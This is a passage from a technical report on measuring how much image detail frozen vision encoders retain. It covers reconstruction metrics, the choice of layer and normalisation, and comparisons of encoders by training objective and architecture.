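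For squared error there is an exact formula. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) defines D(P) as the lowest MSE that any method can reach if the distribution of its outputs lies within a distance P of the distribution of real images, and gives a result from 2021:

D(P) = D* + (max{P* − P, 0})²

D* is the MSE of the ideal squared-error decoder, which outputs the average of all images compatible with the features. P* is the Wasserstein-2 distance between the distribution of those averages and the distribution of real images. This distance is the root-mean-square change needed to turn one set of images into the other under the best possible matching.

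A perfectly realistic decoder has P = 0, so its MSE is at least D* + P*². P*² is at most D*, because pairing each average with its own original is one way of turning one set into the other, and the mean squared difference between the pairs is exactly D*. Perfect realism therefore requires at most doubling the minimum MSE, a loss of 3 decibels, as happens in the striped shirt example.

Under this limit, favoring realistic output can explain at most 3 of the 8.1 decibels between the standard RAE and the 23-layer RAEv2. The rest must come from the features or from less-than-ideal decoders.

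Real decoders can do much worse than the formula requires. Iyatomi kept both halves of the DINOv2-based RAE frozen and trained a small network to adjust the features to reduce the decoded image's squared error. PSNR rose from 18.87 to 18.99, which is about 3% less MSE, but LPIPS worsened from 0.156 to 0.445 and rFID from 3.91 to 21.76.

*On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* (Liu, Zhang and Xiong, 2019) adds a third quantity, the error rate of a classifier run on the restored images, and proves that a method cannot minimise all three at once. A recognition network may therefore do best on a reconstruction that is not the most accurate or the most natural-looking. The chained modules of Rathjens and colleagues fit this pattern, with larger pixel errors but better recognition scores on Swin.

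### Another encoder as the judge

Allakhverdov and colleagues score a reconstruction by the cosine similarity

sim = S(x) · S(x̂) / (‖S(x)‖ ‖S(x̂)‖)

where S(x) is the embedding that a judge encoder gives to image x. A score of 1 means that the two embeddings point in the same direction. They use two judges, a large CLIP model with 14-pixel patches and a large SigLIP 2 model with an input of 256 pixels, and average over COCO validation images.

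The score is useful for checking whether a reconstruction still shows the same kind of scene. It is a weaker measure of detail because both judges were trained mainly to match images with captions, which rarely mention the grain of a table or the exact shade of a wall. A judge may therefore give nearly the same embedding to a sharp picture and a slightly soft one. Each judge also shrinks every image to its own input size, which removes finer detail and makes the score less reliable for comparing encoders across input resolutions.

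The scores may also be biased because SigLIP 2 is both a judge and one of the encoders under test. If SigLIP 2 training preserves some image features and discards others, a SigLIP 2 judge will tend to miss what a SigLIP 2 encoder has lost. The CLIP judge has a similar problem, because the wider comparison includes OpenAI's CLIP and several related models. For the main comparison, between SigLIP 2 and SigLIP, this is a small concern. The CLIP judge also scores SigLIP 2 higher at all four input resolutions, and its p-value is smaller than the SigLIP 2 judge's at three of them. A judge that wasn't trained to match images with captions, such as DINOv2, would still be a better test of the full ranking.

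Cosine similarities are also hard to interpret on their own, because two unrelated photographs usually score well above 0. A tester can get reference points by scoring pairs of unrelated photographs and by scoring originals against copies blurred by known amounts. The gap between two encoders can then be compared to a known change, for example the effect of blurring by two pixels.

### Very small p-values

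Allakhverdov and colleagues support the ranking of SigLIP 2 over SigLIP with two significance tests on 1,000 samples. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test takes the difference between the two encoders' scores for each image, ranks the differences by size, and checks whether the positive ones make up more than half of the sum of the ranks. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this lopsided if the encoders were equally good. The reported p-values range from 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ to 2.3 × 10⁻¹²³.

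Such numbers leave little doubt that a difference exists, but they don't measure its size. A difference of 0.001 could be too small for anyone to see. Yet if SigLIP 2 scored higher by that much on average, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.001 across images, the average would lie about 32 standard errors from zero and the p-value would be below 10⁻²⁰⁰.

The p-value does give some information about consistency. Under the usual normal approximation, p = 2.3 × 10⁻¹²³ (the CLIP judge at 256 pixels) means that differences in favour of SigLIP 2 made up about 93% of the total rank, where 50% would mean no preference. For p = 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ (the SigLIP 2 judge at 384 pixels), the share was about 60%. The advantage was therefore fairly steady in the first case and slight in the second, a difference that is easy to overlook when both results are reported as p < 0.01.

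The second test is a bootstrap, which redraws the sample 100,000 times and counts how often the advantage disappears. Seven of its eight p-values are reported as less than 10⁻³⁰⁰. That many redraws cannot establish a p-value much below 10⁻⁵, so these entries probably mean that the advantage never disappeared. Both tests treat the two decoders as fixed. Retraining them from a different random start could shift the scores of all 1,000 images together, and testing more images would not reveal this.

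A mean difference in similarity with a confidence interval, ideally over several training runs, would be more informative than any of these p-values.

### Scores for text, faces and objects

Wu and colleagues argue that text and faces have little influence on general scores because they take up few pixels. They give cases in which people prefer one of two reconstructions but PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS all rate the other as better. Their benchmark, TokBench, directly measures how legible the text is and how well the faces keep their identity.

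The text part has 6,000 images with 76,126 pieces of text. The tester reconstructs each image, cuts out each piece of text, and runs a text-recognition model on it. T-ACC is the share of pieces that the model reads exactly right, including capitals. T-NED gives partial credit:

T-NED = 1 − average of D(s, ŝ) / max(l, l̂)

D is the number of single-character edits needed to turn the recognised text s into the true text ŝ, and l and l̂ are their lengths. Reading "OPEN" as "OPFN" counts as a failure for T-ACC and scores 0.75 for T-NED. Wu and colleagues keep only text that the recognition model reads correctly in the original image, so a failure suggests a problem with the reconstruction. They also drop text with fewer than 5 pixels per character at the chosen resolution, which they treat as illegible. Because the true text is known, clean letters invented by an adversarial decoder count as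 errors, even though they might improve rFID.

For faces, F-Sim is the cosine similarity between a face-recognition model's embeddings of the original and reconstructed face, computed on 17,700 faces. The face-recognition model is another judge encoder, trained to tell individuals apart. *InsightTok* (2026), which aims to improve text and faces in a compressed image format, reports F-Sim for small faces and for all faces, alongside rFID and PSNR on 50,000 ImageNet images. The split by size matters because Wu and colleagues find that current image compressors perform worst on small text and faces.

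*Scaling Text-to-Image Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Tong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) is closer to the subject of this report because its encoders are frozen. It gives rFID separately for ImageNet, varied web photographs and images of rendered text. With SigLIP 2 as the encoder and a decoder trained only on ImageNet, rFID was 0.46 on ImageNet and 2.64 on text. Adding web and synthetic images to the decoder's training data lowered the text figure to 2.41, and adding images of text lowered it to 1.62. Replacing SigLIP 2 with another encoder, WebSSL, lowered it by a further 0.25, about a quarter of the 1.02 drop from changing the decoder's training data. A poor text score may therefore mean only that the decoder was trained on too little text. A good rFID on text shows that the output resembles images of text, but T-ACC would be needed to show that the words are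 right.

Text recognition can miss colour errors, since a word in the wrong colour can still be readable. *DecQ* (2026) shows cases in which an RAE based on SigLIP 2 keeps an impression of the text but gets its colours wrong. *Improving Reconstruction of Representation Autoencoder* (2026) reports that a rival method, SVG, keeps colours but distorts text, faces and grid patterns. A tester therefore needs to measure both colour and legibility.

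To score objects, *What Your Features Reveal* proposes an Object Reconstruction Rate and scores from a vision-language model. A simpler check is to run the same object detector on the originals and the reconstructions and compare how many small objects it finds in each.

### Choosing a score

PSNR from a decoder trained on squared error is the best starting point for measuring how much detail an encoder retains, because the measured error sets an upper limit on how much the features lack. It needs to be paired with a text or face score to cover small details. rFID is the least informative metric for this purpose, though it is useful for building image generators, which need to produce realistic output.

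| Question | Score | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How far off are the pixel values? | PSNR | PSNR of the mean image |
| Do local contrast and edges match? | SSIM | Whether the computation used colour |
| Does the picture look like its original? | LPIPS | The network, and whether the decoder trained on LPIPS |
| Do the outputs as a set resemble real photographs? | rFID | Number and kind of test images |
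| Does it still show the same scene? | Cosine similarity under a judge from another family | Scores for blurred originals and unrelated pairs |
| Can one still read the text or recognise the face? | T-ACC, T-NED, F-Sim | Results by size, and the score of the original after resizing |

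## Choosing the layer and the tokens to decode

A vision transformer computes many sets of features, and a reconstruction score applies only to the set that was decoded. A base model has patch tokens after the patch embedding and after each of its 12 blocks, usually with a class token alongside them, and often a pooled embedding at the end. "The encoder's features" can mean any of these. Allakhverdov and colleagues decode only the final hidden state and leave a layer-by-layer analysis to future work, so their ranking compares encoders at the last block. Singh and colleagues gained 8 decibels of PSNR, a large improvement, by passing more of a frozen encoder's layers to the decoder.

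### One vector or a whole grid

A ViT-B/16 at 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers in its patch tokens, 196 times as many as the 768 in a pooled embedding of the same width. At 16 bits each, those 768 numbers take up 1.5 kilobytes, about the size of a very small thumbnail, so the pooled embedding could still hold a coarse picture. But CLIP trains the pooled embedding to match the right caption, and that match seldom depends on where things are in the frame.

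*Naturalistic stimulus reconstruction from fMRI*, a tutorial on reconstructing what people saw from brain scans, states that CLIP embeddings cannot be directly turned back into pixels. It offers no measurement of this, but its method is consistent with the claim. One part of the pipeline predicts a 1,024-number CLIP embedding from brain activity, and another produces a rough picture. An image generator starts from the rough picture and uses the embedding to steer the result towards the right category of content. The tutorial scores the predicted embedding by whether it identifies the right photograph out of 300. That takes only about 8 bits of information (log₂ 300 = 8.2), so an embedding can pass the test without recording any fine detail.

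For SAM, "the output of the encoder" could mean the tensor before or after the convolutions that follow the last transformer block. In the version documented by Ultralytics, the encoder returns the tensor after these convolutions, which has 256 channels instead of 768.

Allakhverdov and colleagues list 768 channels for SAM, which suggests that the decoder received the tensor from before the convolutions, though 768 is also the model's width. Printing the shape of the decoder's input would settle the matter. Either way, the 768-channel tensor contained whatever the decoder recovered, because the convolutions compute their output from that tensor alone. But if the decoder received 256 channels, SAM reached its score with a third as many numbers per pixel as SigLIP 2 had, which would change the comparison with other encoders.

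### Adding the layers together

A standard RAE decodes the final layer alone. Singh and colleagues asked what happens when the decoder also receives earlier ones. Placing all the layers side by side would preserve everything, but DINOv3-L has 24 layers, each with 256 tokens of 1,024 numbers for a 256-pixel image. Together they hold 6.3 million numbers, for an image with fewer than 200,000. That is impractical for training an image generator, so Singh and colleagues add the last K layers instead:

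x = z_{L−K+1} + … + z_L

Here z_ℓ is the grid of patch tokens at layer ℓ and L is the number of layers. The sum is the same size as a single layer's grid, the encoder stays frozen, and the addition has no weights to train. The experiments covered every K from 1 to 10, then K = 23, and both reconstruction scores improved steadily as K grew. The table also gives the accuracy of a linear probe, a single-layer classifier that predicts the main object in ImageNet photographs from the features.

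| Layers added (K) | rFID (lower is better) | PSNR (higher is better) | Linear-probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard RAE) | 0.60 | 18.93 | 85.39% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 22.57 | 85.10% |
| 23 | 0.18 | 27.03 | 85.24% |

The probe's accuracy varies by 0.3 points, while the mean squared error falls by a factor of more than six. Someone who chose a layer by probe accuracy would not see that the choice affects fine detail.

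Singh and colleagues also tried combining the layers with a fixed random matrix instead of adding them. At K = 2, the rFID was 0.570 with the matrix and 0.532 with addition. At K = 8, it was 0.268 with the matrix and 0.264 with addition. These differences are small, so the gain probably comes from including earlier layers, with little effect from how they are combined.

It may seem odd that a plain sum can bring detail back, given that the decoder never sees the layers separately. The explanation lies in how a transformer block works. Each block computes an update and adds it to its input, so z_{ℓ+1} = z_ℓ + u_ℓ. The final layer is therefore the first layer plus every later update, all with a weight of 1. Writing m for the earliest layer in the sum, so that K = L − m + 1, the sum becomes

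x = K·z_m + (L − m)·u_m + … + 2·u_{L−2} + u_{L−1}

With K = 23, the contents of the second layer get a weight of 23 and the last update a weight of 1, so early detail that later updates had outweighed becomes prominent again. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap in Representation Autoencoders* describes these features as normalised layer by layer before they are combined, so the exact weights differ in practice. Without that step, layers whose token vectors have larger norms would dominate the sum.

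This is consistent with a loss of detail at the last layer. The encoder computes every later layer from layer m, the earliest in the sum, so the whole sum is a function of layer m (including its class token and any other extra tokens). By the data processing inequality, the sum cannot hold more information about the image than layer m does. The PSNR of 27.03 therefore shows that the second layer of DINOv3-L holds at least that much detail, but it does not show how much the twenty-fourth layer holds.

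Singh and colleagues conclude that frozen vision encoders "contain low-level details for reconstruction". This is true of the network as a whole, but for many encoders it follows almost automatically, because a reversible patch embedding preserves all the detail before the first block runs. A vision-language model that reads the final hidden state gets only the final-layer features, from which the decoder scored 18.93. The experiment does not show whether the final layer has lost the detail or holds it in a form that this decoder cannot use. Training larger decoders on the final layer alone would help distinguish these possibilities.

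The difference can affect models that use the encoder's features. Singh and colleagues trained a model to predict the next frames of a navigation video from these features. With a standard RAE, the number of windows on a building changed from one predicted frame to the next, while RAEv2 kept the scene more stable. They credit much of the improvement to the earlier layers, although RAEv2 also changes how the prediction model is trained.

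### Which layers supply the detail

PSNR rises by 4.5 decibels between K = 7 and K = 23, but the sweep has no values between 10 and 23, so it cannot show which of the earlier layers cause the increase. *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap*, from September 2026, examines single layers within the 23-layer average. Leaving one shallow layer out of the average lowers a standard decoder's PSNR by up to 3 decibels.

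The decoder had trained only on the average of all 23 layers, so some of the 3-decibel loss could come from the unfamiliarity of a 22-layer average rather than from the loss of what the missing layer held. The paper tests this with a second decoder, trained on random subsets of layers. Each layer drops out with a probability of 0.95, but at least one always remains, so slightly more than half of the training inputs consist of a single layer.

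This decoder loses less than 0.5 decibels when a shallow layer is removed. It also scores slightly higher than the standard decoder on the full average (27.52 against 27.04 decibels). Most of the standard decoder's 3-decibel loss therefore came from its narrow training, and the remaining layers hold much of the same detail.

The five shallowest layers still contribute the most, as measured by their Shapley values. The paper calculates a layer's Shapley value by adding the layers one at a time in random orders and averaging how much the PSNR rises when that layer is added. The result agrees with *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model*, in which Kim, Kim and colleagues extracted 6,600 features from all the layers of vision transformers and found a progression from low-level patterns to high-level meaning. Rathjens and colleagues also found that reconstruction error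 rises with depth, though less in a ViT than in DETR.

One layer of a vision transformer can probably give a much sharper reconstruction than another even when a similarity measure scores the two as nearly identical. Allakhverdov and colleagues cite a well-known 2021 finding by Raghu and others that a vision transformer's representations stay very similar from layer to layer. That work used centred kernel alignment, which compares which inputs two layers represent as similar. The measure gives most weight to the directions in which the features vary most. Fine texture probably accounts for little of that variation, so losing it would barely change the score.

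Singh and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Bolya and others on an encoder called Perception Encoder. The paper's subtitle is "The best visual embeddings are not at the output of the network". That is a good reason not to choose the last layer by default, but it doesn't show where the pixels are most recoverable, since the best layer for a task may have already dropped detail irrelevant to that task.

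### Token lengths and what normalisation discards

In large vision transformers, a few patch tokens have a much larger norm (vector length) than the rest. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2024), Darcet and colleagues found these tokens mostly in plain background areas. They argued that the network reuses those positions to store information about the whole image. When they gave the network extra tokens, called registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared.

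If the network has reused the token for a patch of sky, that token may retain little about the patch. The decoder can usually fill in the patch from its neighbours, so the PSNR should hardly drop, but a faint detail there, such as a distant aircraft, might disappear.

Allakhverdov and colleagues scale every token to unit length to suppress such outliers. This discards the tokens' original lengths, and how much information is lost depends on where in the network the tokens come from.

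Immediately after the patch embedding, a token is Wp + e, where p is the list of pixel values in the patch, W is the trained matrix and e collects the position embedding and any other constant. For a ViT-B/16, W is square and almost certainly invertible. If the decoder receives only the token's direction u, then every patch of the form

p = W⁻¹(t·u − e), with t > 0,

looks the same to it. When t·u is much longer than e, changing t roughly multiplies all the pixel values in the patch by one factor, so brightness and contrast change together. The decoder has to guess the right value from the surrounding patches and from what photographs usually look like.

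At the output, dividing by the length may cost nothing. Many vision transformers finish with a layer normalisation,

y = γ ⊙ (z − μ)/σ + β

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the entries of token z, and γ and β are learned vectors that are the same for every token. This step discards μ and σ, and with them the original length. Scaling y to unit length afterwards loses practically nothing more. The entries of (y − β)/γ must have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and normally only one length of y satisfies both conditions, so a decoder could in principle work the length out from the direction.

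A tester should state whether the tokens come from before or after the final normalisation. A system that reads the normalised tokens never receives their original lengths, so a decoder meant to represent that system should not receive them either. In a comparison across depths, scaling to unit length may put earlier layers, whose tokens have not been normalised, at a disadvantage. To check this, a tester can give the decoder the logarithm of each token's length as an extra channel and see whether the PSNR rises. Allakhverdov and colleagues report no run with the lengths restored.

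### Measuring a curve

What an encoder retains is best described by decoding several depths under one protocol and plotting the score against depth. For a 12-block model, suitable points are the patch embedding and the outputs of blocks 3, 6, 9, 11 and 12. Each depth needs its own decoder trained from scratch, with the same design, training images, number of steps and treatment of token lengths. Reusing a decoder from another depth would repeat the problem with the missing shallow layer. The chained modules of Rathjens and colleagues would save training time, but their errors accumulate, which could make the curve fall even if the features had lost nothing.

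Training a separate decoder for each depth is slow. Allakhverdov and colleagues trained their decoders on three A100 graphics processors in 6 to 24 hours, depending on resolution. If each decoder takes that long, six depths would take 36 to 144 hours per encoder. A faster option is to train one decoder on randomly chosen layers, following *Rethinking the Reconstruction-Generation Gap*. Its score at any one depth is a lower limit, because the same network has to decode every depth.

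The first point on the curve, decoded from the patch embedding, tests the decoder itself. With 16-pixel patches and a width of 768, the patch embedding should preserve the image almost perfectly. If the decoder reaches only 30 decibels there, the decoder or its training is limiting the score, so a score near 30 at block 6 is not evidence that the first six blocks lost anything.

The reconstruction score should not rise with depth by more than it would vary if the decoder were retrained from a different random start. Suppose block 6 scores 24 decibels and block 9 scores 26. The tester could run the block 6 tokens through the next three blocks of the frozen encoder and then through the block 9 decoder, and get 26. The block 6 features therefore support at least 26 decibels, and the decoder trained on them recovered less detail than it could have. The best estimate for any depth is the highest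 score found at that depth or later. This holds only if the tester keeps all the tokens, because patch tokens alone can gain information from the class token or the registers.

Two encoders with the same final score can have very different curves. One might stay at 30 decibels until block 10 and then fall to 20, while the other declines steadily from block 2. Someone building a system that needs to read small print could use the first encoder's features from block 10 and keep most of the detail. To keep as much with the second encoder, they would have to use features from about block 2, which would skip most of the processing that makes the encoder useful.

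## Comparing encoders by architecture and training objective

Encoders can give different reconstructions because they differ in training objective, architecture, size, training images or input resolution. Allakhverdov and colleagues conclude that encoders trained on image-based tasks retain "significantly more image information" than those trained on tasks such as matching images with captions. Their best evidence is the comparison of SigLIP with SigLIP 2, which share an architecture.

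### SigLIP against SigLIP 2

SigLIP is trained to match images with captions, and SigLIP 2 adds captioning, self-distillation and masked prediction. At 224, 256, 384 and 512 pixels, images reconstructed from SigLIP 2's features were closer to the originals than those reconstructed from SigLIP's, whether similarity was measured with CLIP or SigLIP 2.

The table below shows how consistent this advantage was, but not how large. It lists the share of the total rank that favours SigLIP 2, calculated from each of Allakhverdov and colleagues' Wilcoxon p-values by the same method as in the section on scoring.

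| Input (pixels) | CLIP as judge | SigLIP 2 as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 224 | 84% | 91% |
| 256 | 93% | 89% |
| 384 | 85% | 60% |
| 512 | 91% | 81% |

The two judges give similar results except at 384 pixels, where they differ by 25 points on the same reconstructions. Under the CLIP judge, results differ by at most 9 points between resolutions. The study does not explain the result at 384 pixels.

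Allakhverdov and colleagues write in their conclusion that SigLIP and SigLIP 2 share datasets, but SigLIP 2 also had the multilingual data and extra fine-tuning described earlier. Either difference could affect how well an encoder handles the photographs in COCO. The study's list of encoders has no SigLIP at 512 pixels, but its p-values cover that size and a 512-pixel checkpoint exists, so the list is probably incomplete.

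Even if the data made no difference, the comparison could not show which of the three added tasks helped. Calling all three image-based is also a stretch, since captioning produces text and masked prediction in SigLIP 2 trains the network to match features rather than pixels. Self-distillation and masked prediction started only in the last 20% of training, so a checkpoint saved just before that point would have been trained on captioning but not on the other two tasks. Decoding both that checkpoint and the final one would largely separate the effect of captioning from that of the other two.

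### The wider ranking

Allakhverdov and colleagues also trained decoders for CLIP-type models, DINOv2, InternViT and SAM. They report that encoders with vision-based objectives score higher and that higher input resolution gives better reconstructions, citing InternViT at 448 pixels, SigLIP 2 at 512 and SAM at 1,024. The abstract of *Feature Inversion as a Lens on Vision Encoders* likewise describes "consistent gains with image-centric objectives and higher spatial resolution". However, objective and resolution vary together in this set of encoders, which makes their effects hard to separate.

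| Encoders | Training objective | Input (pixels) | Tokens | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five CLIP-type models | Matching images with captions | 224 | 196 | 86 |
| SigLIP | Matching images with captions | 224 to 512 | 196 to 1,024 | 93 |
| SigLIP 2 | Matching, captioning, self-distillation, masked prediction | 224 to 512 | 196 to 1,024 | 93 |
| InternViT, two versions | Matching, alignment with a language model | 448 | 1,024 | 304 |
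| DINOv2 | Self-distillation, masked prediction | 518 | 1,369 | 87 |
| SAM | Segmentation | 1,024 | 4,096 | 90 |

Every CLIP-type model takes images 224 pixels on a side, while the two encoders whose objectives involve no text take images 518 and 1,024 pixels on a side. SAM's decoder receives 21 times as many tokens as CLIP's. If SAM's reconstruction is better, the reason could be its segmentation training, its larger input or the MAE weights it started from.

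InternViT is an exception. Its training relied on text throughout, yet Allakhverdov and colleagues list it among the encoders that reconstruct well, so an image-based objective can't be the reason. Its input resolution or its size could explain the result. It has more than three times as many parameters as the others and outputs 1.74 numbers for each number it takes in.

Comparisons within a single resolution are more reliable. At 224 pixels, the study has five CLIP-type models plus SigLIP and SigLIP 2, all with 196 tokens of the same width. Four of the CLIP-type models (from OpenAI, LAION, Meta and Apple) share a caption-matching objective and differ mainly in their training data, so the spread of their scores gives a rough idea of how much data alone can change the result. If that spread were as wide as the gap between SigLIP and SigLIP 2, the change from English to multilingual data could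 explain the gap. Allakhverdov and colleagues do not discuss the spread. The fifth model, EVA-02, was trained with masked prediction before caption matching, so comparing it with the other four would be a small test of masked prediction.

### Encoders with equal numbers of tokens

Zheng and colleagues compared three encoders while largely controlling for resolution. They encoded 256-by-256-pixel images as 256 tokens with each encoder and trained a decoder of the same design for each. The rFID (lower is better) was 0.16 for MAE, 0.49 for DINOv2 and 0.53 for SigLIP 2.

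MAE and SigLIP 2 are the most closely matched pair, since both have 16-pixel patches, a width of 768 and the full 256-pixel input. DINOv2 receives the image at 224 pixels per side, which is 23% fewer pixels in total, so its scores are harder to attribute to its training objective. Even MAE and SigLIP 2 differ in training data, since MAE was trained on ImageNet, which also supplied the test images, while SigLIP 2 was trained on web data.

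These rFID scores do not measure how accurate each reconstruction is. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026) followed the same recipe with the same three types of encoder in *RAE-AR*, a study of image generators that produce one token at a time, and also measured PSNR and SSIM. The last column gives linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet.

| Encoder | rFID, Zheng and colleagues | rFID, Yu and colleagues | PSNR, Yu and colleagues | SSIM, Yu and colleagues | Linear probe, Zheng and colleagues |
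|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE-B | 0.16 | 0.64 | 29.4 | 0.91 | 68.0% |
| DINOv2-B | 0.49 | 0.62 | 19.2 | 0.64 | 84.5% |
| SigLIP 2-B | 0.53 | 0.70 | 19.7 | 0.66 | 79.1% |

MAE has by far the highest PSNR of the three encoders. Its typical error is about 9 grey levels out of 255, against 27 for SigLIP 2 and 28 for DINOv2, so its squared error is roughly a tenth of theirs. All three decoders were trained with the same mix of losses, so the adversarial loss alone cannot explain the gap. Yu and colleagues attribute MAE's lead to its training on pixels.

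The two studies' rFID values for MAE differ by a factor of four, and Yu and colleagues do not comment on the difference. The lower value fits MAE's PSNR better, since the 23-layer RAEv2 has a PSNR of 27.03 and an rFID of 0.18. Their paper also repeats its LPIPS and SSIM values, digit for digit, as precision and recall in a table on generated images. The values are plausible as reconstruction scores, so the copying error is probably in the generation table. The PSNR for DINOv2 is close to the 18.87 that Iyatomi reports for an RAE with that encoder. MAE's PSNR of 29.4 has no such confirmation, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

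Zheng and colleagues also compared the small, base and large versions of DINOv2, which have widths of 384, 768 and 1,024. Their rFIDs were similar, at 0.52, 0.49 and 0.52. For a 256 × 256 image, the small version outputs 98,304 numbers, half the image's 196,608. They infer that even small encoders preserve enough low-level detail for decoding, though PSNR would test this better than rFID does. All three versions were trained to imitate the same larger DINOv2 model, which may have made their features more alike than their sizes suggest.

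### Whether training for meaning discards detail

All three encoders beat the SD-VAE, and MAE reaches an rFID of 0.16. Zheng and colleagues cite these results against claims like one they quote from an earlier paper, that encoders trained to capture meaning "can only reconstruct an image with high-level semantic similarities".

MAE's score is weak evidence against the old view because MAE was trained to predict pixels, and its linear-probe accuracy is the lowest of the three. The claim is about encoders like DINOv2 and SigLIP 2, which beat the SD-VAE only on rFID and are about 7 decibels worse on PSNR. *DINO-Tok* describes the same problem as a trade-off between texture and semantics in frozen DINO features, and adds features from a shallow layer because the deep ones suppress fine texture.

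Still, the quoted claim is too strong. A reconstruction that shared only its general meaning with the original would have arbitrary colours and objects in the wrong places. Its PSNR would probably be no higher than the mean image's, which is somewhere between 10 and 13 decibels on COCO, judging from the errors Rathjens and colleagues report. DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 reach 19 to 20 decibels on ImageNet, so their final layers must retain a good deal of layout and colour.

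The same kind of decoder recovers much less pixel detail from the final layers of DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 than from MAE's. It is still unclear whether the missing detail is gone or just hard to decode. A larger decoder, trained on more data with squared error as its only loss, might close part of the 10-decibel gap to MAE.

### Why an objective keeps or drops detail

Caption matching puts little pressure on the encoder to preserve detail, because its loss depends on the image only through the pooled embedding. Picking the right caption out of 32,768, the batch size used for CLIP, takes log₂ 32,768 = 15 bits, while the image has 150,528 pixel values. The loss does not penalise a patch token for holding the grain of a table, since the pooling step can ignore it, but it also does not prevent later blocks from obscuring that grain with their own updates.

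Masked prediction works differently depending on whether the target is pixels or features. Let c be the visible patches and t the target at a hidden patch. With squared error, the best possible prediction leaves an average error of

E[Var(t | c)]

which is the part of the target that the visible patches do not determine. In MAE, t consists of pixels, so the encoder cannot change it. The only way to reduce the loss is to make better use of the visible patches, whose colours, edges and textures help to fill the gaps. The loss applies only to hidden patches, so MAE never had to reproduce the visible ones exactly, and its high PSNR is a by-product.

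DINOv2 and SigLIP 2 use features from a slowly updated copy of the network as the target, so training can also reduce the loss by making the features easier to predict. For example, if no visible patch shows where the stripes on a hidden sleeve begin, the loss is lower when the features omit the stripes' position. The actual losses use cross-entropy rather than squared error, but the same reasoning applies. DINOv2 training also changes colour and sharpness at random between crops, so the loss is lower when the pooled output is unaffected by either.

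Predicting features at particular patches requires more local content than matching captions does. This would explain why SigLIP 2 does better than SigLIP and worse than MAE, although no single study has compared all three.

Segmentation requires precise boundaries but less detail about the texture inside them. Captioning requires the details that captions mention, which may include the words on a sign but seldom the typeface.

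The objective that retains the most pixel detail is not necessarily the best for other purposes. *Vision Foundation Models as Generalist Tokenizers for Image Generation* (2026) compares pretraining objectives and concludes that contrastive learning combined with masked feature prediction is the best basis for an image tokenizer, which supplies a generator with its tokens. Yu and colleagues found that generators trained on MAE features, with no further adjustments, produced images with an FID of 67.6 (lower is better). With DINOv2 features the FID was 15.1, although DINOv2's reconstructions have about ten times the squared error of MAE's.

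### Classifiers and a detector

Architecture can force a loss of detail regardless of the training objective. Rathjens and colleagues decoded each stage of Swin, the patch-merging transformer. The PSNR figures below come from their end-to-end decoders, and the grid sizes and block counts are those of the standard base-size Swin at 224 pixels.

| Swin stage | Grid | Width | Numbers out per number in | Blocks | PSNR |
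|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56 × 56 | 128 | 2.67 | 2 | 44.3 |
| 2 | 28 × 28 | 256 | 1.33 | 2 | 35.6 |
| 3 | 14 × 14 | 512 | 0.67 | 18 | 22.0 |
| 4 | 7 × 7 | 1,024 | 0.33 | 2 | 18.2 |

The largest drop comes at stage 3, where the output first has fewer numbers than the image. That stage also contains 18 of the 24 blocks, so patch merging and depth could both be responsible. DeiT III, a classifier that never merges patches, falls to 24.0 decibels after its last block. The plain ViT falls from 38.3 decibels after the patch embedding to 22.2 at the output. The number of features stays constant in these two networks, so the transformer blocks must account for most of the decline.

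The study's sharpest contrast is between the ViT, trained to classify images, and DETR, trained to detect objects. In the earlier recolouring experiment, false colours survived in the ViT but faded in DETR. Rathjens and colleagues saw similar changes in shape. In images decoded from DETR's later stages, sunflowers became a generic green plant, a horse turned to face the other way, and bollards and a picture frame vanished. Objects that DETR failed to detect, such as a bicycle, also faded from stage to stage. The ViT reconstructions kept the objects' shapes and positions. This fits the PSNR figures, where even DETR's first stage has a lower value (17.8) than the ViT's output.

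To find out where each network stores local detail, Rathjens and colleagues replaced 20% of the tokens with noise. In the ViT, the noise appeared only in the corresponding patches of the reconstruction, even when it was added before the transformer blocks. DETR's reconstruction instead showed plausible content in those patches. They suspected that the ViT relies more on its class token to gather information than on exchanges between patches. When they switched off self-attention among the patches and fine-tuned the network, it still classified about 69% of ImageNet images correctly. Such a classifier can leave its patch tokens largely unchanged, which would help explain why they keep so much detail.

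Neither the task nor the training data seems to be the main cause of the difference. A detector reports only the class and bounding box of each object, so it may not need the exact colour of a bus. But when Rathjens and colleagues trained DETR to classify ImageNet photographs, the drift towards typical shapes and colours remained. A canoe changed colour, a panda changed size and orientation, and people disappeared because they were irrelevant to the label. The ViT had learned from 300 million images, but DeiT III, which has the same architecture, also kept fine detail after training on the much smaller ImageNet.

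The remaining possible cause of the difference was the backbone. DETR passes the image through ResNet-50, a convolutional network, before its transformer begins, whereas the ViT starts with a single matrix. When Rathjens and colleagues removed the ResNet's upper blocks and retrained, each removal made the reconstructed colours and shapes more faithful. With only two blocks left, the reconstructions looked most like the ViT's, though classification accuracy was about 15% lower. They conclude that the backbone is a major cause of the difference but not necessarily the only one, and suggest testing a DETR with a ViT backbone.

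The size of the token grid may be part of the explanation. For an image of 640 by 480 pixels, DETR's backbone produces a grid of 20 by 15 tokens. At DETR's usual width of 256, the transformer represents the image's 921,600 values with 76,800, or one for every twelve. Removing ResNet blocks normally makes the grid finer, so the truncated versions could have kept more detail both because they had more tokens and because their features were less abstract. Changing the number of blocks while holding the grid size fixed would separate these two effects.

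### Retraining an encoder to hold more detail

If the training objective determines what an encoder keeps, changing the objective should recover some detail. The fine-tuning experiment by Rathjens and colleagues, described earlier, supports this. Images became sharper, but classification and detection got worse as reconstruction received more weight in training.

Chang, Cha and Ye (2026), in *Hyperspherical Autoencoder for High-Fidelity Image Reconstruction and Generation*, sought a smaller sacrifice. They replaced DINOv3's patch embedding with a trainable four-stage convolutional network, and kept the pretrained transformer blocks frozen. The new part trained alongside a decoder on pixel error and LPIPS, plus a penalty for departing from the original DINOv3 features:

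1 − (z_S · z_T) / (‖z_S‖ ‖z_T‖)

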